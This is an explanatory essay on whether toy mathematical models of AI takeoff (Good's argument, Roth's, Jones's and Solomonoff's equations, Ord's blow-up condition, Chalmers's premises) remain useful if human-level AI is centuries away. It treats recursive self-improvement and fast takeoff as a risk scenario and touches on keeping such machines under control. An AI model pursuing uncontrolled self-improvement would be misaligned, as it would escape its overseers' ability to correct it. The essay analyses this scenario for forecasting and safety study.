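# Whether toy models of AI takeoff are useful if human-level AI is centuries away or impossible

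## What a takeoff model is and what "centuries away" assumes

Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from about human level to far beyond it, and the speed of that growth. A takeoff model is a small set of equations for how fast AI capability would grow once AI did much of the work of improving AI. Writers differ slightly on where takeoff starts and ends. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) has it start when AI can do all coding and end at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

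Many of these models are toy models, whose makers leave out nearly everything so that a reader can see how a conclusion follows from a few assumptions. A toy model of takeoff usually has no chip factories, rival companies or budgets. It may have one number for capability and one rule for how current capability affects future progress.

Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, whether or not it is conscious. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, also focuses on performance when she answers the objection that machines will never truly think. She argues that replacing "intelligence" with "capability" shows that the dispute is about words, because the worry was always whether a system can solve problems and pursue goals effectively.

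A timeline is the time until human-level AI exists, though people use the word loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things a speaker may mean by it, including the time until a system has some particular skill, until AI changes the physical world, and until humans drop out of AI research. Two people who name different years may therefore not be disagreeing. Timelines are also separate from takeoff. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2028 or in 2300, and in either case expect takeoff to last a weekend or forty years.

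### Good's argument and Roth's question

Almost every takeoff model is based on a four-step argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965.

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
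4. Its successors can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Later writers call this loop recursive self-improvement. AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it might start inside a company. The company trains a model that is better than its best researchers at improving AI, which gives it a strong incentive to hand the research over to the model. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so the company could immediately run many copies around the clock.

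Good's argument is conditional on someone building a machine that is a better designer than any human. It contains no date, so it would be equally sound or unsound in 1965, 2026 or 2400. It also leaves the speed of improvement open. Such a machine could still find each further improvement harder than the last, in which case it could keep improving without an intelligence explosion. People write toy models to work out whether design ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, which is a quantitative question.

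In 2018, Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, connected such a model to the question of how far away superintelligence is. He granted that a superintelligence would be dangerous if it existed, but asked whether it wasn't premature to worry when the field was not even very good at recommending products. He took this to be the view of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Roth read Ng as arguing that the same effort achieves more when applied to nearer problems, not that superintelligence will never be a problem.

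The standard reply, which Roth also set out, is that superintelligence might look centuries away until a chain reaction produces it. Roth borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a simulated Einstein working on AI at high speed. At first it makes a breakthrough every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it faster. If each one shortens the wait for the next by a tenth, the waits are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on, and they never add up to more than 90 days. After a month the machine still needs about six days for a breakthrough, after two months about three, and on day 80 only one. Nearly all the breakthroughs come in the last ten days, and an observer who judged by the first month would not have expected this.

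Readers who replied to Roth also pointed out that in 1929 no existing technology came close to an atomic bomb or a Moon landing, yet the first was 16 years away and the second 40. These cases show that experts can misjudge how far off a technology is. They aren't evidence for a self-feeding loop, because people did all the work in both.

Roth regarded the explosion as the main argument for working on superintelligence early, so he wrote a toy model to see what the explosion required, and came away doubtful. He believed, or at least allowed, that superintelligence was very far off, but he still had a decision to make now that depended on the model's result. Ng's advice looks sound unless the loop accelerates sharply, in which case a distant-looking date is no reason to relax. One reply pointed out that the case for early work need not rest on an explosion. Its writer guessed that the conceptual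 problems would take ten to thirty years to solve, which would mean someone has to start before the need is obvious.

### Far off, never built, impossible

There are two positions on what such models are worth to a person who doubts that human-level AI is near.

On one view, people can learn from a takeoff model however far away human-level AI is. The equations relate the pace of improvement to the capability already reached, and they contain no dates. They also describe some things that already happen, such as research getting harder or easier as a field matures, and tools speeding up the making of better tools. A reader who works through the model learns what "self-improvement" would have to mean for growth to speed up, and can apply that lesson to ordinary research productivity.

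The opposing view is that a model is useful only if it describes something. If no machine could ever do the research, an equation for machines that improve themselves describes nothing, and no decision can depend on its solution. Such a model is useless, and it may also do harm, because neat curves can make a fantasy look scientific. People who hold this view can still accept simplified models of things that exist.

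The two positions conflict less often than their holders suppose, because the first is about how far off human-level AI is and the second is about whether it is possible at all. The phrase "centuries away or impossible" combines three claims that have different consequences.

*Far off* means that human-level AI will exist, but not for a long time. If so, everything in a takeoff model may still come true later.

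*Never built* means that human-level AI will not exist, for whatever reason, such as cost, the collapse of research or a decision not to build it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, want AI companies to pause or slow frontier development because they expect a fast and dangerous takeoff. If a permanent version of that policy succeeded, nobody would ever observe the takeoff, and a model of it would be part of the reason.

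Human-level AI is *impossible in principle* if logic, mathematics or physical law rules it out. A lack of skill or money today doesn't make it impossible in this sense, and it could be possible in principle yet never exist. Only impossibility in principle fully supports the charge that takeoff models are idle.

Whether human-level AI is "far off" depends on what the wait is compared with. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote about the consequences of seeing, "within centuries", AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *When Is "Soon"?* that it is seldom enough to say something will come soon, without saying that it will come quickly compared with something else that matters. A cancer is urgent because it kills faster than doctors find cures. If cures came a hundred times faster, a patient might not mind the disease progressing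 ten times faster. By the same reasoning, three hundred years is long compared with a research career, but it might be long or short compared with the time institutions would need to adapt, depending on how quickly they too were changing by then.

### The premise in December 2026

The claim that human-level AI is centuries away has held up poorly. The most striking recent forecast is the 10 November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss its human ones than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work,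 a milestone closer to human-level AI, will arrive before 2028.

Their largest single reason was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. The miss is evidence both that progress is faster than they had thought and that their modelling can go badly wrong within a quarter. The methods they list for the new forecast include what they call a toy model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, which yields superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone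 can sustain the loop.

Other close observers are more cautious, but their forecasts differ only by years. Mowshowitz gives somewhat under even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, ruled out artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for roughly human-level AI) in 2026 and 2027 and doubted that many people would still disagree in public. Less than a year later, Lifland and colleagues put the odds that he was wrong at nearly even.

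Surveys reach a wider group and give later dates. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060. The 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was much later, at 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

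The gap of 69 years is hard to defend. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, defined the first milestone as AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when machines could do so for any occupation. An AI that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should come no later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the difference as an effect of wording and adds that optimists about the field may be more likely to take part. Anyone citing "what researchers think" can therefore choose between a few decades and nearly a century from the same people. In 2022, respondents to the occupations question put even odds more than 140 years away, so a very long timeline was quite recently an ordinary answer to one reasonable question.

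A newer and smaller panel used a more detailed definition, which is in most respects easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and does not require AI to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

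Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already reported similar dates, with a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. There is now a better record to judge such forecasts against. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test for claims about 2050, but these errors do not support the view that the surveys' dates are far too early.

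Some people still expect human-level AI to take centuries. The best known is the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he says that the wait he predicts in expert surveys is usually ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person's. In a 2025 interview quoted in *best thing i read this week* (2025), he said that AGI "could be 300 years away" because researchers are working with the wrong kind of stuff. He compared their work to Newton's alchemy, which was bound to fail because turning one element into another requires changing its nuclei, and nobody then knew that nuclei existed. Physicists did eventually learn to do this, so the analogy suits the claim that AGI is far off but not the claim that it is impossible.

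Brooks disagrees with the surveys partly because he defines human-level AI differently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still holds that no robot before 2050 will have any real idea of its own existence, or understand people as a six-year-old does. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published in Luckbox, he said that an AGI equivalent to a human would need full awareness, and that "some things just take hundreds of years to achieve." An AI could do nearly all human intellectual work and still not meet his definition. Apart from the definition, he also doubts that scaling up present methods will produce human-level AI.

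Hanson's older estimate was two to four centuries. He had asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human level in twenty years, and he assumed the same pace would continue. That assumption conflicts with Good's argument, and if METR is right about Anthropic, the pace is no longer constant.

Outright denials that human-level AI is coming are easier to find in opinion writing than in forecasts. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, argues that AI covers only a thin slice of intelligence and that AGI will not arrive soon, "if ever". That phrase leaves open whether he thinks AGI is distant or impossible, and the claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle needs a separate argument.

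The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100 that AGI exists. That 20% includes the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that it is impossible, and that it arrives by 2100 but the panel cannot agree that it has. The question of what takeoff models are worth if human-level AI is centuries away or impossible therefore rests on a premise that most forecasters now think is false, though few would give it zero probability.

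## Writing down the simplest model

Roth's model has two quantities that change over time. R is the amount of AI research done so far, which can be thought of as the number of breakthroughs, and I is the intelligence of the system that does the research. Two assumptions connect them.

1. Research accumulates at a rate equal to intelligence. In the notation of calculus, dR/dt = I, where dR/dt is the speed at which R is growing at a given moment. A system that is twice as intelligent makes breakthroughs twice as often.
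2. Intelligence depends only on accumulated research. Roth mostly used a power, I = R^a, where the exponent a sets how much intelligence a given amount of research buys.

Substituting the second assumption into the first gives dR/dt = R^a. R appears on both sides, which represents the feedback loop in Good's argument, since research gets faster as more of it accumulates.

The outcome now depends on the exponent a, because doubling the accumulated research multiplies intelligence by 2^a. If a = 1, intelligence doubles too. Roth compared this to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. If a = 1/2, research must quadruple for intelligence to double. Roth described any value of a below 1 as a case of diminishing returns.

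### What the curves look like

School calculus is enough to solve the equation. If R starts at 1 and a is anything except 1, the solution is

R = (1 + (1 − a)t)^(1/(1 − a))

and raising this to the power a gives intelligence. When a = 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential e^t. The table shows intelligence after 12 and 120 units of time, starting from 1 in every row.

| a | Intelligence at time t | At t = 12 | At t = 120 | Shape |
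|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (1 + 2t/3)^(1/2) | 3 | 9 | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| 1/2 | 1 + t/2 | 7 | 61 | Straight line |
| 2/3 | (1 + t/3)^2 | 25 | 1,681 | Parabola, curving upwards |
| 1 | e^t | about 163,000 | about 10^52 | Exponential |
| 3/2 | 1/(1 − t/2)^3 | none | none | Infinite at t = 2 |

In the first row, the machine improves itself and its research speeds up, but each further gain in intelligence takes longer than the last. At a = 1/2, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel exactly, so intelligence increases linearly. At a = 2/3, the gains get larger over time, but each doubling of intelligence still takes longer than the last.

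The doubling time stays the same only at a = 1. Roth plotted a version in which intelligence doubles at each step, and after 1,000 steps intelligence was a number with more than 300 digits. The line on the graph looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. He also tried a much more pessimistic rule, in which intelligence is the logarithm of accumulated research. Under that rule, intelligence was still below 17 after a million steps, and reaching 30 would take roughly 370 billion steps.

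When a is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that intelligence would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout, which no exponential does. With a = 3/2, intelligence is 8 at t = 1, a thousand at t = 1.8 and a million at t = 1.98, and it passes every finite number before t = 2. Roth added this case in a postscript after Hadi Elzayn pointed it out to him.

These labels describe the long run and can mislead anyone who reads them as speeds. With a = 0.9, growth is "only polynomial", but intelligence still passes ten billion by t = 120. Exponential growth can be very slow. Roth noted that a quantity growing by 1% a year grows exponentially, but that nobody expects a "wealth explosion" in a savings account to fund their retirement.

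### The returns exponent

Most later writers use a single quantity, capability, and the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is capability, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the returns exponent, which measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. Roth's model fits this form. If A is his intelligence I, his two assumptions imply r = 2 − 1/a, so his values for a of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 give r values of −1, 0, 1/2 and 1. If A is his accumulated research R, then r is simply a. The shape of the curve depends on which of the two is called capability, but growth is exponential when r = 1 either way.

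Doubling times are the easiest way to see what r does. Under this equation, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

- If r is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. At r = 0 each takes twice as long as the last, and at r = 1/2 each takes 41% longer. Growth is slower than exponential.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
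- If r is above 1, doublings keep getting shorter. At r = 2 each takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and all of them together fit into two years. Growth is singular.

The last case has the same arithmetic as Alexander's simulated Einstein, whose endless series of breakthroughs fits into 90 days. Using such an equation doesn't require believing in an infinite machine, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field does. People who use these models expect some limit to take effect before the date when the equation reaches infinity. They think only that singular growth may fit a large part of the climb better than an exponential would, much as an exponential fits the early spread of an epidemic that later runs out of people to infect.

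*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works through the same fork without calculus. In its example, a fixed stock of computer hardware runs one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power an AI needs, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. Two AIs need three months for the 6 papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose the next doubling takes only 3 papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each wait is three-quarters as long as the last, and all the waits, including the first, add up to eight months. Ideas get harder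 to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers per doubling grows by a smaller factor than the number of AIs, which doubles each time. In the general equation, r is about 0.4 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second.

Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but for the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, which is Roth's a. Both exponents equal 1 at the threshold but differ everywhere else, which can mislead anyone comparing sources. Their 0.7 is about 0.57 in the equation above, and their 3 is about 1.67. They also estimate how long doublings take at these two values, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At their 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is a fizzle by definition, but it still improves the software about thirtyfold within a year. At their 3, the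 next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Deriving r from Jones's equation

So far r is just a number that someone picks. Economists have a way to build it out of things that can be observed, and it comes from a problem that had nothing to do with AI. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model to fit the evidence. Its central equation, in Ord's notation, is

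dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The other two letters represent the model's economic assumptions.

λ (lambda) measures the *stepping-on-toes effect*. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them make less than twice as much progress. If λ = 1 there is no such loss. If λ = 1/2, a field needs four times the researchers to go twice as fast.

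β (beta) measures the *fishing-out effect*. People find the easy ideas first, as they catch the easy fish first, and later ideas take more work. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes this clearer, because the left-hand side becomes the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β.

If β = 0, a fixed team can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, whereas if β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth rate the team can achieve.

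With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever there is any fishing-out, so growth slows down and an explosion is impossible. Technology can keep growing at a steady percentage only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which keeps the fraction constant. If the number of researchers grows by n% a year, technology then grows by λn/β% a year. With λ = 1/2 and β = 1, for example, 2% more researchers each year gives 1% more technology. In Jones's model, technology doesn't create the extra researchers, so he concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

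AI could change that. Suppose machines do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour one unit of computing power yields. If C is the total computing power, the amount of labour is L = CA. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the workforce. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If computing power stays fixed, then δC^λ is a constant and can be called k. The equation is dA/dt = kA^r again, with

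r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore singular when λ is greater than β, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when β is greater. When A doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but easy ideas are also used up, which divides percentage growth by 2^β. In this model, the answer to the question that Good's argument left open depends on whether λ or β is larger. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. Economists have tried to measure λ and β for human research, with widely varying results.

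The derivation also shows that "diminishing returns" has two meanings in this debate. Roth's model is Jones's equation with machine labour, no stepping on toes (λ = 1) and β = 1/a. Returns diminish in Roth's sense when a is below 1, which means β is above 1, but in Jones's sense they diminish whenever β is above 0. When β is between 0 and 1, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last, but Roth's condition for an explosion is still met. Eth and Davidson's second story, where the papers per doubling rise from 2 to 3, lies in this range. So even if AI research has diminishing returns in the sense that ideas are getting harder to find, it doesn't follow that an explosion can't happen.

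The substitution L = CA leaves out human researchers and represents AI progress as running more workers of the same quality. Ord says this makes it a model of a "labour explosion" and not really of an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since an automated laboratory could also try to make its workers cleverer.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

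In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord showed in 2026 that this results from using a power of A and isn't true of feedback in general.

He started from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that turns present capability into a rate of progress, provided the rate is always positive. If capability is rising at a rate of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the small gains between the starting level A₀ and infinity gives the length of the whole climb:

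t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral converges (adds up to a finite number), capability reaches infinity at a finite date. If it diverges, capability may grow without limit but never reaches infinity. Ord calls convergence the *blow-up condition*. Roth had used the same test, which mathematicians call Osgood's test, to settle the case above a = 1.

With f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is exactly 1, so the climb takes one unit of time. With f(A) = A it is the logarithm of A, which increases for ever, and the growth is an ordinary exponential. Ord's new case is between the two:

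dA/dt = A log A.

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises with A, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the blow-up condition fails. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, an exponential inside an exponential. Capability squares at regular intervals. Starting from 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10^16. After ten intervals it has more than a thousand digits but is still finite.

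Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because it requires r to be exactly 1. Rules like A log A, which give faster than exponential growth without a singularity, also seem to occupy a narrow range, since the slightly stronger A(log A)² is already singular. Ord replied that the range looks this narrow only if f is assumed to be a power of A. He suggested that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same rule for a similar reason, and because it avoided infinity. Ord grants that any fishing-out or stepping on toes could easily push growth out of this range. However, the range becomes much wider when a model includes the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes.

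Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow a curve close to e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This curve outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. A reader who knew only the power-law equation would conclude that growth must become infinite at some date, and might try to calculate it. More generally, whether the integral converges depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels of capability. Slow progress could be followed by much faster progress, or the reverse. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range are evidence about an explosion but can neither confirm it nor rule it out without strong assumptions about the form of f.

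### The dispute over returns

Roth took his results as a reason to doubt an exponential intelligence explosion. He wrote that it depends on AI design being one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns at all, which he thought unlikely and contrary to experience. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied at length in the comments on the post.

Roth had supposed that "singularity" was a loose term for exponential growth. Christiano first objected that many people who worry about AI expect growth to be faster than exponential until energy or raw materials run short. He thought history supported them, because technological progress over the very long run looks more like a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time, than like an exponential. Anyone who had predicted that growth would stop accelerating at 0.03% a year, or at 0.3%, would have been wrong, so he put the burden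 of proof on people who now expect the acceleration to stop at 3%.

Growth in the leading economies has not sped up over the last century, which is a problem for this argument. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* offers an explanation. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, richer people began to have fewer children, which broke this loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI systems could replace human labour in both production and research, more output would again lead to more researchers, restoring the loop. On this account, growth before 1880 is a better guide to an economy with such AI than growth since then. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on a single history, and the estimates for the early part of that history are rough.

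Christiano's second objection was that Roth had wrongly treated I = R as an extreme case. In that case, each breakthrough adds a fixed amount to intelligence. Christiano found it at least as natural for each breakthrough to add a fixed percentage, say 10%, and thought this more common in practice. If each breakthrough adds one unit, the waits between breakthroughs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, and intelligence grows exponentially. If each breakthrough makes the system 10% faster, the waits shrink by a constant factor and never add up to more than 11 times the first one.

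Alexander's Einstein works in the second way. Roth had quoted that story as the argument he meant to examine, but even the most favourable case he plotted had weaker feedback than the story does. He conceded the point, replying that linear feedback was more plausible if breakthroughs produce multiplicative gains, which he called "a simple point that I hadn't thought about".

Multiplicative gains don't guarantee an explosion, because the tricks may also become harder to find. Eth and Davidson combine the two effects. Suppose each idea makes AI software 10% better, and finding the next one always requires the total research ever done to grow by some fixed percentage. The result is Roth's power law again. If the research total has to grow by 5% for each idea, a is about 2 and growth is singular. If it has to grow by 20%, a is about 0.5 and progress fizzles. The threshold is at 10%, where the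 two percentages match. The theory gives no reason to expect one side of it over the other, so one has to look at data, as Christiano also concluded. The main evidence for the power law is that many industries have followed it. For decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of total production. Eth and Davidson admit that this evidence is mostly indirect, since making more solar panels is not the same as doing more research, and that a mistake here could overturn their whole analysis.

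Another reader doubted that a single exponent could describe the whole course of self-improvement. Many activities, such as building a business or learning an instrument, have accelerating returns early on and diminishing returns later. Similarly, the same system could have an r above 1 for a while and below 1 later. This fits Ord's warning about limited measurements.

Christiano's third objection was about what Roth had held fixed. Roth's system gets cleverer but never gets more computers. In the growth models that economists commonly use, output is the product of technology and capital, and people can invest output in either. The effect on Roth's result is easy to work out. Let capital be K and let technology be R^ε, where ε (epsilon) may be small, so that output is R^ε × K. Put half of the output into research and half into building machines. R and K then grow at the same rate, and if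 both start at 1 they stay equal, so that

dR/dt = ½ R^(1 + ε).

The exponent is above 1 for any positive ε. With ε = 1/3, which gave the slowest curve in the table, growth becomes singular at t = 6. Even if technology does not improve (ε = 0), machines that build machines give exponential growth. Roth's condition for an explosion, that returns to research must not diminish, applies only if the stock of hardware is fixed.

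This reply is mathematically correct, and it fits Coefficient Giving's finding that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can substitute for labour. But this version would be slower than the software version because factories and power stations take time to build. Christiano himself thought it might take years rather than weeks. The equation also includes no human workers, so machines would have to mine the ore, build the plants and repair them, which is a stronger requirement than human-level AI as defined by intellectual work.

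## Separating what depends on the arrival date from what does not

The right-hand side of dA/dt = kA^r does not contain the time t. The equation therefore gives the same curve for takeoffs that begin in 2030 and 2330 from the same starting values, with the second shifted 300 years later. The arrival date matters only if it changes the starting capability, the pace k or the exponent r.

Many modellers rely on this separation. They start their models at or near human-level AI and leave it to others to estimate when that will arrive.

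### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985) gave an early example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that machines about as good at science as a person already exist, and that people spend a fixed sum each year on more of them and set them to work on computer science. C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. He had two equations, in which a dash means "rate of change of".

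- C′ = Rx. The community grows as fast as money can buy machines. R is the yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, the equivalent of the whole human community in a year.
- (log x)′ = AC. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Here A is a constant and not capability. With people alone, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

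The second equation can be rewritten as x′ = ACx. The growth of C therefore itself changes at the rate Rx′ = AC × Rx = AC × C′, and summing this from the start gives

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

When C is large, the squared term dominates, and the equation behaves like the power law with r = 2. Growth is singular for any positive budget R.

The time to infinity is the integral of dC/(A(C² − 1)/2 + R) from C = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff gave 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* repeats these figures. They are slightly too high. Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, but the errors are too small to affect Solomonoff's conclusions.

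Most of the growth comes late. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size, and it passes a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the model reaches infinity. Solomonoff did not expect infinite growth to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He claimed only that hundredfold growth in those 11 years seemed very likely.

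As Sandberg points out, Solomonoff's model implicitly sets t = 0 at the moment when machines reach near-human intelligence. Solomonoff estimated the date of that moment separately and much less precisely. He thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he estimated would take 1 to 50 years. Replacing his 50 years with 500 would not change either equation.

### Chalmers's two timescales

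*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) makes the same separation in words. It uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Its argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

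Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and said the precise values weren't very important. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers avoided defining the term as anything that would prevent AI++, because that would have made the argument almost empty.

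Only the first premise is about when AI arrives. The other two are conditional, so a person can accept or reject them regardless of whether or when they expect AI to arrive. A failed forecast doesn't refute them either. Chalmers quotes an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996, in which machines of human ability double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months. Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2021. That year passed without one, so he was wrong about when machines would reach human ability, but his mistake doesn't show whether their speed would then double at these shrinking intervals.

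The conditional premises can themselves be false. If machines reached human level and each further gain then took twice as long as the last, the "within decades" premise might be badly wrong. A takeoff model can help us find out what has to be true for the two premises to hold.

### What a longer wait changes

Neither of Solomonoff's equations contains a date, but R depends on the price of computing when the model starts, and so on the start date. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after 40 years. Spending $10 million a year would then buy the equivalent of a tenth of the community each year, which is the case R = 0.1.

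On the same price trend, the same $10 million gives R = 0.01 in about 2012 and R = 1 in about 2038. His three cases can therefore represent the same budget at three arrival dates.

| Year human-level software arrives | Price of 10,000 machines | R | Years from arrival to infinity | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1 billion | 0.01 | 21.4 | 2033 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 0.1 | 11.0 | 2036 |
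| 2038 | $10 million | 1 | 4.5 | 2043 |

If the software arrives 27 years later, the takeoff ends only ten years later. Hardware is a hundred times cheaper by then, so the takeoff runs almost five times as fast.

The same thing happens in the software model built on Jones's equation, where k = δC^λ and C is now total computing power. If computing power per dollar doubles every ten years, a century's delay means that the same program on the same budget starts with about 1,000 times (2^10) as many machine researchers. If λ = 1/2, because researchers get in one another's way, progress is 32 times as fast, and a doubling of capability that would have taken a year takes eleven days. If λ = 1, it takes less than nine hours. Whether progress explodes or fizzles depends on the exponent r = 1 + λ − β, which does not contain C, so a longer wait speeds up the whole curve without changing which of the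 two happens.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument by several AI researchers that hardware as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap, and that people would then find the software for human-level AI within a couple of decades. Critics answered that people could have fast computers and still not know how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

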